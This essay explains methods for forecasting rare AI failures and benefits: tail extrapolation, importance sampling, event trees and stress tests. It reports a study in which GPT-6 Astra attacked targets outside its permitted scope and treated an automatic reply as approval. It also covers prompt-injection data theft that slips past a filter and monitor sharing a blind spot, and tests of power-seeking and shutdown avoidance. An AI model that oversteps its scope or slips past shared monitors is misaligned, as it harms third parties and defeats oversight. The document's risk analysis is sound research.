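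The forecast is sensitive to the few points that determine the line. If the worst test query had about a third of the probability, 10⁻⁶·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be an eighth as high.

The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail, the extreme end of the distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three types of distribution, and the method assumes the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues support this choice with an analogy to how models improve with more training, but they don't prove it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that the method can underpredict the worst case when the tail has a different shape. Safety training doesn't necessarily fix this, because lowering every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape unchanged.

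Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models, and on versions of them from before safety training, using requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. They had another model write 100,000 queries for each topic, then used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. When forecasting the chance of at least one bad output, they reused some queries to reach totals of up to 500,000. For their baseline, they assumed that the scores of all the queries followed a normal distribution, so ordinary queries affected the forecast for extreme ones.

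The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor error in brackets.

| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any one query | 1.7 (about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.80 (about 6) | 3.66 (about 4,500) |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

The tail method was better on all three, and it underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. But a factor of 50 is still a large error, and the baseline was not hard to beat, since a good fit to typical queries won't necessarily hold for extreme ones.

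Most of these tests also measured something narrower than harm. To save computing time, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, or one key word in it, so other ways of giving the same information didn't count. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole replies and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The average error for the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten), while repeating the highest probability seen in the test gave an error of a factor of three (0.47 powers of ten). The failures in this test were much more common than those in the main tests, so the method didn't have to extrapolate as far.

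The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote multiple-choice questions about such situations and varied the standing instructions a business might give the model. Their forecasts of the share of instructions that led the model to choose the bad option were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. When they averaged the model's answers over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does with real tools.

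These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody could afford to generate enough to check.

### Oversampling risky conversations

A developer can also test a larger share of the conversations in which failure seems likely, then adjust the estimate to account for this. Suppose that 1% of conversations are risky, perhaps because the user asks an agent to delete files. The model does serious damage in one in 200 of these, and almost never in the other 99%. The developer can replay at most 2,000 conversations.

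A random sample would include about 20 risky conversations and would miss the failure about 90% of the time. If the developer instead replays 1,000 risky and 1,000 ordinary conversations, it should see about five failures, all in the risky group. Five in 2,000 is 250 per 100,000, but that figure is far too high because risky conversations make up half the sample and only 1% of real use. The developer has to weight each group by its real share:

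0.01 × 5/1,000 + 0.99 × 0/1,000 = 5 per 100,000

This is called stratified sampling. It gives a good estimate for the risky group, but the rule of three still applies to the ordinary one. If 1,000 ordinary conversations show no failures, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, which would add 297 per 100,000 to the total. A random sample of 2,000 with no failures would have given a smaller upper bound on the total, about 150 per 100,000. Oversampling therefore helps when the developer has good reason to believe it knows where the failures are, but it can't establish that there are none elsewhere.

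Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases. Each case gets a weight equal to its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. In the example, a risky conversation has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this method to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular query. They sample replies from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to misbehave, and calculate

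estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / A(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give reply xᵢ, A(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered copy would, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if an automated judge classifies the reply as harmful and 0 if not. A harmful reply that the copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a case.

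Angell and colleagues tried this on 313 harmful requests, using five small models with public weights. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Importance sampling matched the results of such large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would usually contain no harmful replies at that rate. Some of its estimates were much lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary replies can't confirm.

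Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate with Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but the most harmful of 25 innocent rewordings raised it to 28%. A precise estimate for one query may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when another user asks for the same thing in different words. The researchers accurately predicted the worst case among held-out queries from a sample of the others. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so most of the held-out queries would have been variants of ones in the sample.

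The method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, and the judge's mistakes carry over into its estimates. The tests also covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering, so they provide little evidence about agents.

Importance sampling can also give an estimate of zero for an event that is possible. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest events, searches for triggering inputs often found none, so the estimate was zero. An alternative method based on the model's internal activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that an overestimate may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks, where missing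 a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

### A failure that needs a new tool

Suppose a new model is the first that can pay invoices from a user's bank account, and the failure is paying a forged one. No earlier user could have given a model this job. The overall failure rate is

r = (1 − s) × r_old + s × r_new

where s is the share of conversations that use the payment tool, r_new is the failure rate in those conversations, and r_old is the rate in all the others. If s is 1% and the model pays a forged invoice in one of every 1,000 payment conversations, a billion conversations will include 10,000 such payments.

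A million clean conversations from the old model would give a bound of 3,000 failures in a billion, less than a third of the true 10,000. Three billion clean conversations would lower the bound to one in a billion, but the true number would be the same. More samples of old use improve the estimate of r_old but provide no information about r_new, so they make the developer more confident in a wrong forecast. Waymo avoids the equivalent mistake by not using its miles on surface streets to make claims about freeways.

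Tail extrapolation doesn't solve the problem of estimating harms from a new tool. A model without a payment tool has zero probability of paying in response to any old query, so the scores are undefined and there is no line to fit. The developer could give the new model the tool and replay the old queries, some of which might ask it to check an invoice. But the people who wrote those queries didn't expect the model to pay, and no fraudster had yet written an invoice to deceive it. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a more capable model, but leave both for later research.

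Importance sampling fails for a related reason. It can reweight only cases that had some chance of appearing in the test. Payment conversations have a share of zero in the old data, so their weight would be s divided by zero. Testers can write payment conversations themselves, which removes the zero, but they still have to guess s. If they find one failure per 1,000 payment conversations and s could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the forecast ranges from 1,000 to 50,000 failures in a billion conversations. Replaying more old conversations would not narrow that range. The testers also have to guess what the forged invoices will look like, which affects the failure rate.

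Examining the model's internals might reveal a failure that no past conversation has triggered. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton considers such methods more promising than testing from the outside, partly because rare failures can become much more common when conditions change. But the experiments so far have used tiny models with one to four layers. They also measure a probability over a specified set of inputs, so a forecaster would still have to describe how people will use the payment tool.

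The developer can estimate r_new by giving the tool to a limited number of customers. If 30,000 payment conversations pass without a failure, the bound on r_new is 1 in 10,000. With s at 1%, that allows at most 1,000 failures from the tool in a billion conversations. The developer could not have obtained this limit from any number of old conversations. The limit holds only if later conversations resemble those in the trial, and they may not, because fraudsters have little reason to study a payment tool until many people use it.

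## Building adverse scenarios and recalculating the forecast

An adverse scenario is a specified chain of events, worse than expected but possible, that someone assumes when recalculating a forecast. A developer that gives a model a new tool has no record of the tool's use to sample, but it can still describe how the tool might lead to harm and work out how much harm would follow.

Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant that reads a business's email and customer files and can send messages. Criminals will hide instructions in emails to make the assistant send them customer records. The developer expects 10,000 such attempts in the first six months and ten to succeed. It expects businesses to notice each theft after two days, by which time the assistant will have sent out 100 records, so it forecasts 1,000 stolen records in all. These figures are invented.

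### What a scenario has to specify

To recalculate that forecast for bad conditions, the developer should:

1. name the harm in units that someone can count, here stolen customer records;
2. name the actor, including their skill and money, here criminals who can write a convincing email but can't break into the network themselves;
3. list what the actor and the model can reach, here the inbox, the customer files and outgoing mail;
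4. choose a safeguard that fails and give the cause, because the same cause may disable other safeguards;
5. set the scale, such as the number of attempts;
6. set the time to detection, because losses usually grow until someone notices;
7. recalculate the forecast from the start with these figures.

Forecasters can easily leave time to detection out of a scenario, and many tests provide no evidence about it. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as a hard target for AI hackers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, took control of the part of the network that held research, and its median run took 15.4 hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. Given this result,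 a company whose staff notice intruders within an hour should make a very different forecast from one whose staff take a week.

### An event tree with a shared cause

In the invented example, an attempted theft must get past three safeguards to succeed. The developer has trained the assistant to ignore hidden instructions, a filter checks outgoing messages, and a monitor can stop the assistant if it behaves oddly. In separate tests, each safeguard fails 10% of the time. An event tree divides the attempts at each safeguard in turn into those it stops and those it misses. If the failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which gives the ten thefts in the forecast.

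But the filter and the monitor are AI models too, and the developer trained them on much the same examples as the assistant. Suppose criminals find a disguise that none of the three recognises, and use it in 2% of attempts. All 200 of those attempts succeed. Each safeguard still fails 1,000 times in 10,000 overall, so it must fail in 800 of the other 9,800 attempts, or 8.2% of them. If these other failures are independent, about five more attempts succeed. In general, with N attempts, a share d that uses the disguise, and an average failure rate f for each safeguard,

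thefts = N × [d + (1 − d) × ((f − d)/(1 − d))³]

| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Assistant obeys | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filter also misses | 100 | 265 |
| Monitor also misses (theft) | 10 | 205 |

The shared cause makes the number of thefts 20 times higher, although each safeguard has the same failure rate in both columns. A developer that tests the safeguards one by one can't tell which column describes its system, even if its tests include the disguise as often as real attempts do. To find out, it would have to test the filter on messages that got past the assistant. The filter misses 10% of those if failures are independent and 27% with the shared cause. Of the messages that get past both, the monitor misses 10% if failures are independent and 77% with the shared cause.

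The disguise also delays detection, because businesses learn of most thefts from the monitor. Suppose they now notice after 20 days. At 50 records a day, each theft takes 1,000 records and the total is 205,000, about 205 times the original forecast.

If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals will find such a disguise, the original forecast of 1,000 records is still the most likely result. But the average over both cases is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 205,000 = 21,400 records, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. A developer deciding how much insurance to buy would need the average.

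The filter and the monitor can also fail together without the involvement of a skilled criminal. A configuration error can turn off both, and so can an outage at a supplier that runs them.

### How a stress test differs from its relatives

The calculation with the disguise is a stress test, which makes several conditions worse together, for a stated reason, and recalculates the result.

A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time to see which ones matter most. Doubling the number of attempts would raise the forecast to 20 thefts, and so would doubling any one safeguard's failure rate. Even if one safeguard failed every time, the forecast would be only 100 thefts. A developer that ran only these calculations would not get 205, because they all treat the safeguards' failures as independent.

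In a reverse stress test, the developer starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the conditions that would produce it. If 100 thefts would force it to withdraw the assistant, it can look for every change that would cause that many, such as ten times as many attempts, the complete failure of one safeguard, or a disguise that appears in slightly more than 0.9% of attempts. The staff can then discuss which of these is easiest to imagine, and they may find that they had never considered the disguise.

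The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for an earlier stage, before anyone has scenarios. Team members imagine that their project has already failed, and each writes down why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts about a plan their colleagues like. The exercise produces stories of failure to use in the other methods, but no probabilities.

A worst-case test gives an attacker the best conditions they could plausibly have and measures how the system responds. The developer might hire skilled attackers and let them attack the assistant for a month with the filter and monitor off. Their success rate would show how heavily the product depends on those two safeguards, but not how many criminals have the same skill or patience.

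### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

Stress testing is most developed in banking. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recalculates the finances of the country's largest banks for a hypothetical recession. In its "severely adverse" scenario for 2026, unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10%, while house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve uses models to combine the scenario with data from each of 32 banks and project their losses, revenue and capital over the next two years. Capital is the money a bank has from shareholders and past profits, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

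According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*, the banks would lose $708 billion in this recession, and their combined capital would fall from 12.8% of their risk-weighted assets to a low of 11.2%. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* shows that the low differs widely between banks, from 9.2% for Wells Fargo to 15.3% for UBS Americas. The Federal Reserve uses the results in part to set how much capital each large bank must hold.

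The Federal Reserve says its scenarios "are not forecasts". It doesn't say how likely the recession is, so the $708 billion isn't an estimate of what banks will lose. The severity of a "severely adverse" scenario also varies from year to year. The 2025 scenario had a larger fall in economic output than the 2026 one (7.8% against 4.6%) but a smaller fall in commercial property prices (30% against 39%). A bank with many office loans might therefore find the 2026 test harder, while another bank might find it easier.

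Two features of the Federal Reserve's bank stress tests would be useful for AI. Every bank faces the same hypothetical recession, so the results are comparable, and the Federal Reserve publishes a draft of the scenario for comment before it runs the test. AI developers mostly write their own scenarios. If two developers each report that their model would do little harm in a bad year, readers can't tell whether they imagined equally bad years.

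### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed through

The United States had used a stress test to set capital requirements once before, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call the result "a spectacular failure". In September 2008, after house prices had collapsed, the government had to take control of both companies.

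The three economists studied the part of the regulator's model that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two faults, each of which made the predicted losses too low. The regulator never changed the model's structure or parameters while the rule was in force, and its house-price scenario was too mild.

An example shows how the two faults combine. Suppose a regulator's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default if house prices fall by 10%, and 4% if they fall by 20%. Lenders then become less careful, and twice as many borrowers now default at any given fall. Prices drop by 20%, and 8% of borrowers default. If the regulator had tested a 10% fall with the old model, it would have expected 2%. Correcting only the scenario, or only the model, would have raised the forecast to 4%, half the true figure.

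Leaving a model unchanged is also a problem for AI forecasts, and probably a worse one, because AI changes faster than mortgage lending. AISI spent five months building a cybersecurity test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An event tree also becomes outdated if its failure rates are based on what attackers could do last year.

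The problem of choosing too mild a scenario applies less directly to AI. The mortgage regulator couldn't cause a housing crash, so it had to guess how bad one might be. An AI developer can create some adverse conditions, by turning off a model's safeguards or training a copy for misuse, and measure the result. It still has to guess how many attackers there will be and how long they will go unnoticed, and it can be too optimistic about both.

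### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested an adverse scenario in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Tests of the released version would give little evidence of what a determined attacker could do after removing its safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

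On one biology test with long written answers, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored higher than human experts on the same test, but it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The researchers compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. On four further biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

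The altered gpt-oss generally outperformed other open models in biology, though usually by a small margin. On the SecureBio tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the dangerous biological capability already available from open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group agreed that the altered model did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI released the weights.

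The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it was, because the researchers altered only their own model and compared its worst case with the others' ordinary performance. Other limitations could make the tests understate the risk. OpenAI used the best methods it had in the summer of 2025, but anyone who has the weights can keep them and apply better methods later. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below the threshold.

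To turn the result into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how many people with that expertise and budget want to cause such harm, and how many of them would otherwise use another model. Wallace and colleagues don't attempt this, and say their paper isn't a final verdict on the risk of the release.

### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

The gpt-oss study measured what a model can do for an attacker. In September 2026, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, which tests what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack anyone. They used an AI model to write 100 scenarios in which an agent has to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet seems to be reachable by accident. The agent's instructions list the parts of a network it may attack, which don't include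 the internet. The researchers modelled the scenarios on real cases, including one in which agents under test at AISI had targeted real people and organisations.

Other AI models simulated every tool and website, so the agent could do no real damage. The researchers ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's cyberattack filters turned off. They counted how often the agent attempted a complete supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, in none. Some runs ended before the agent had finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

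Ten of the 100 scenarios were the ones in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly unfair to Astra. But those ten could account for at most 10 percentage points of the gap, which is almost 23 points.

The researchers then changed one assumption by adding a sentence to the ten scenarios saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it. A developer could therefore greatly reduce this risk with clearer instructions. With so few runs, the remaining rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

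In 82% of runs of those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. The software always sent an automatic reply telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The test therefore represents agents that work without supervision, and doesn't show what Astra would have done if a person had refused.

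The researchers think the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. They think this may have made its behaviour worse rather than better, since some of the attacks may have happened because Astra believed nothing was real. They still find the behaviour concerning.

OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This can be true even if AISI's result is right, because the overall rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 10,000 resembles AISI's scenarios. At the rates AISI measured, Astra would attempt 2.9 of these attacks per 100,000 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.6. Astra could easily offset that difference by committing fewer violations in the other tasks. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks would have included only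 about five tasks of this kind, with about a one in five chance that it contained no such attack.

To use the 29.2% in a forecast, someone would also have to estimate how many of the attacks OpenAI's filters would stop when they are on.

### Putting probabilities on a scenario

When there are no records of how often a scenario occurs, forecasters can ask experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI models had reached certain abilities or that governments and companies had taken certain precautions.

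In the full study, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, that increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Conditional estimates can be combined with a separate estimate of whether the condition will hold. If we treat the 0.3% as the risk without the new abilities, and q is the probability that models have them, then

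annual risk = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × 0.3%

If q is 50%, the risk is 0.9%. People who disagree about how fast AI is improving can put in their own values of q and see how much of their disagreement about the risk comes from the difference in q.

Nobody will be able to score these estimates for a long time, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely at either rate (97% at 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5%). Researchers can test smaller predictions in the meantime. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices were known, the institute asked forecasters to predict them and to say how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute reports that the forecasters' risk estimates moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. Some forecasters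 may have followed the group, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that the new estimates are more accurate.

Another approach is to estimate each stage of the scenario separately, as in an event tree. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six parameters, from the number of people with the means and intent, through their chances of success, to the probability of an epidemic and the number of deaths. It draws on past cases of bioterrorism, reference classes from other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. Separate estimates let a critic dispute one stage without rejecting the rest, but errors in the six parameters multiply.

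### What the European Code asks for

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires scenarios but specifies little about their content. Under Measure 2.2, a developer must write "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified, and their number and level of detail must also be "appropriate". Measure 3.3 requires the developer to build on these scenarios with state-of-the-art risk modelling, which the Code defines as a structured way of specifying how a risk might come about. Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm.

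That estimate can be a probability distribution, but it can also be a single word. The Code's examples of acceptable estimates include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". A developer could therefore write a careful event tree and then report its conclusion in a form that no later event would clearly contradict.

The Code doesn't require developers to consider whether several safeguards might fail from the same cause. Its closest provision is Measure 4.1, which requires a safety margin, an allowance for the chance that the risk estimate is wrong. The margin must account for the possibility that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. In the invented example, if the developer doubled its forecast from ten thefts to twenty as a safety margin, the forecast would still be too low by a factor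 of ten if criminals found the disguise.

### Does a detailed story seem likelier than it is?

A scenario has to be specific before anyone can calculate with it, but each added detail makes it less likely. "Criminals steal 100,000 records" must be at least as probable as "criminals find a disguise, sell it online, and other criminals use it to steal 100,000 records", since every case of the second is also a case of the first. People often judge the longer story to be likelier, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability.

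This is a serious problem if a developer reads its scenarios and then decides how worried to be. It matters less in a stress test like the Federal Reserve's, which measures how bad the result would be without estimating its likelihood. A forecaster who needs a probability can first estimate it for the general outcome, then divide it among the scenarios. If they think there is a 5% chance that criminals steal 100,000 records by any route, the probabilities of the separate routes can't add up to more than about 5%, unless several are likely to happen together.

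An event tree also helps, because it makes people multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario. Five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, have only a 33% chance of all happening. But someone who wants a low number can misuse the tree by splitting one route into more and more steps and ignoring other routes to the same harm.

The epidemic survey avoided part of the problem by asking about any human-caused epidemic above a certain size. But the experts also had to imagine an AI model as good as a team of virologists, which may have made an attack easier to picture. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could be due to this, and the survey can't show how much.

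### Can anyone write a complete list?

Whoever writes the scenarios will leave some risks out, and people tend not to notice what is missing. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people assigned a larger share of failures to "all other problems", but not nearly enough to account for the missing branches. A developer that adds up the risks on its own list would probably also underestimate the risks it left out.

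AISI has this difficulty too. It drew its Astra scenarios from failures that had already happened. According to Help Net Security, it concluded that finding failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question".

Outsiders could write the list of scenarios, since they have less reason to leave out ones that would delay a release, but they can still choose mild ones, as a regulator did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The European Commission's Code has developers consult past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which can find a failure that nobody has described.

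A reverse stress test can also help when the causes are unknown. The owner of the email assistant can plan for the loss of all its customer records without knowing how it might happen. For example, the owner could limit how many records the assistant can read in a day. A limit of 50 would still work against a disguise that nobody has thought of, as long as the limit doesn't depend on the same AI models.

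A developer can also use its own record to estimate how many incidents its scenarios miss. Suppose its earlier releases led to 40 serious incidents, and 24 of them (60%) matched a scenario written beforehand. If its scenarios for the next release predict 30 incidents, the corrected forecast is 30/0.6 = 50. Someone outside the developer should decide which incidents count as matches, because a vague scenario such as "misuse by criminals" would match almost anything. The corrected forecast may still be too low, since incidents that nobody foresaw are likely to take longer to detect.

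## Forecasts of benefits, and weighing them against harms

The developer of the email assistant could prevent every theft by not releasing it. A developer that releases the assistant is predicting that its benefits will outweigh the thefts, and outsiders can test that prediction too.

### What a benefit forecast has to state

A promise that an assistant "saves time on email" is too vague to test. The forecaster has to state who benefits, what the alternative is, and what they have already subtracted from the benefit. If a clerk takes ten minutes to write a letter, but an assistant can draft it in one minute and the clerk can check the draft in four, the assistant saves five minutes. If the clerk already had an older assistant that saved four minutes, the new one saves only one more. The employer benefits only if the clerk does something useful with that minute.

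A gain on a task is time saved or better work on that task. A gain to a firm is more finished work, or the same work at a lower cost. The gain to society also includes what customers, competitors and bystanders gain or lose. A model that writes better advertisements could double one firm's sales by taking customers from another, and society would gain little. Before a release, developers mostly have evidence about tasks, so to forecast gains to firms or society they must assume what people will do with the time they save.

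### Programmers who expected to save time

Even a forecast about tasks can get the direction wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. The tasks were on large projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

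Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The table compares this with what people had expected, and the last column gives the factor error for the ratio of time with AI to time without it.

| Source of the estimate | Estimated change in time | Factor error |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.6 |
| Programmers, after the trial | −20% | 1.5 |
| 34 economists | −39% | 2.0 |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.9 |
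| Baseline: AI makes no difference | 0% | 1.2 |

The crudest baseline was more accurate than any of the forecasters. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times when they could use AI. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, even after using it for months. A good record on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that the same people can answer another kind.

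The experts had some reason to be optimistic because earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found large time savings, including one of 56% for building a simple web server. METR's programmers worked on projects they already knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that people working on small or unfamiliar projects might well have saved time.

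The models in that trial are now old, and METR began a second trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explain that they consider the second trial's results unreliable. METR estimates that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

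More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from joining. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made their time on any one task hard to measure. If the 18% is roughly right, the original forecast of 24% was badly wrong for early 2025 but would have been fairly accurate for the end of that year.

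Asking people how much they gain is easier, but their answers depend on what they are asked and how. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. One reason may be that AI leads people to take on jobs that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one. The respondents also predicted that by March 2027 the value of their work would be 2.5 times what it would be without AI, up from 2 times in March 2026. METR could repeat the survey to test that prediction, but the results would still be workers' own estimates.

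Another solution is to give every participant AI and compare models. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and asked them all to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to replace an old model, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

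### From faster code to finished software

Programmers can write far more code without producing much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar ones a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in their total use during the first three months.

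A forecaster could truthfully report a gain of 180%, 30% or zero, depending on the stage measured. The study isn't a randomised trial, and people may adopt a tool when they are about to get busy. The researchers tried to limit this problem by matching programmers on their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on tools without AI. They had little evidence on quality and none on software that firms build for internal use. New apps may also need more than three months to find users.

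Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the human work that has to follow the coding, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. We can illustrate this with a standard formula, giving code and review equal weight and starting both at 1:

finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

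The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Doubling the amount of code raises finished output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. More code can't raise output further unless people also do more review. If code and review both double, output doubles.

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found the same bottleneck in data from 718 firms. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the amount of code rose by 30%, but the average review time rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase in completed software.

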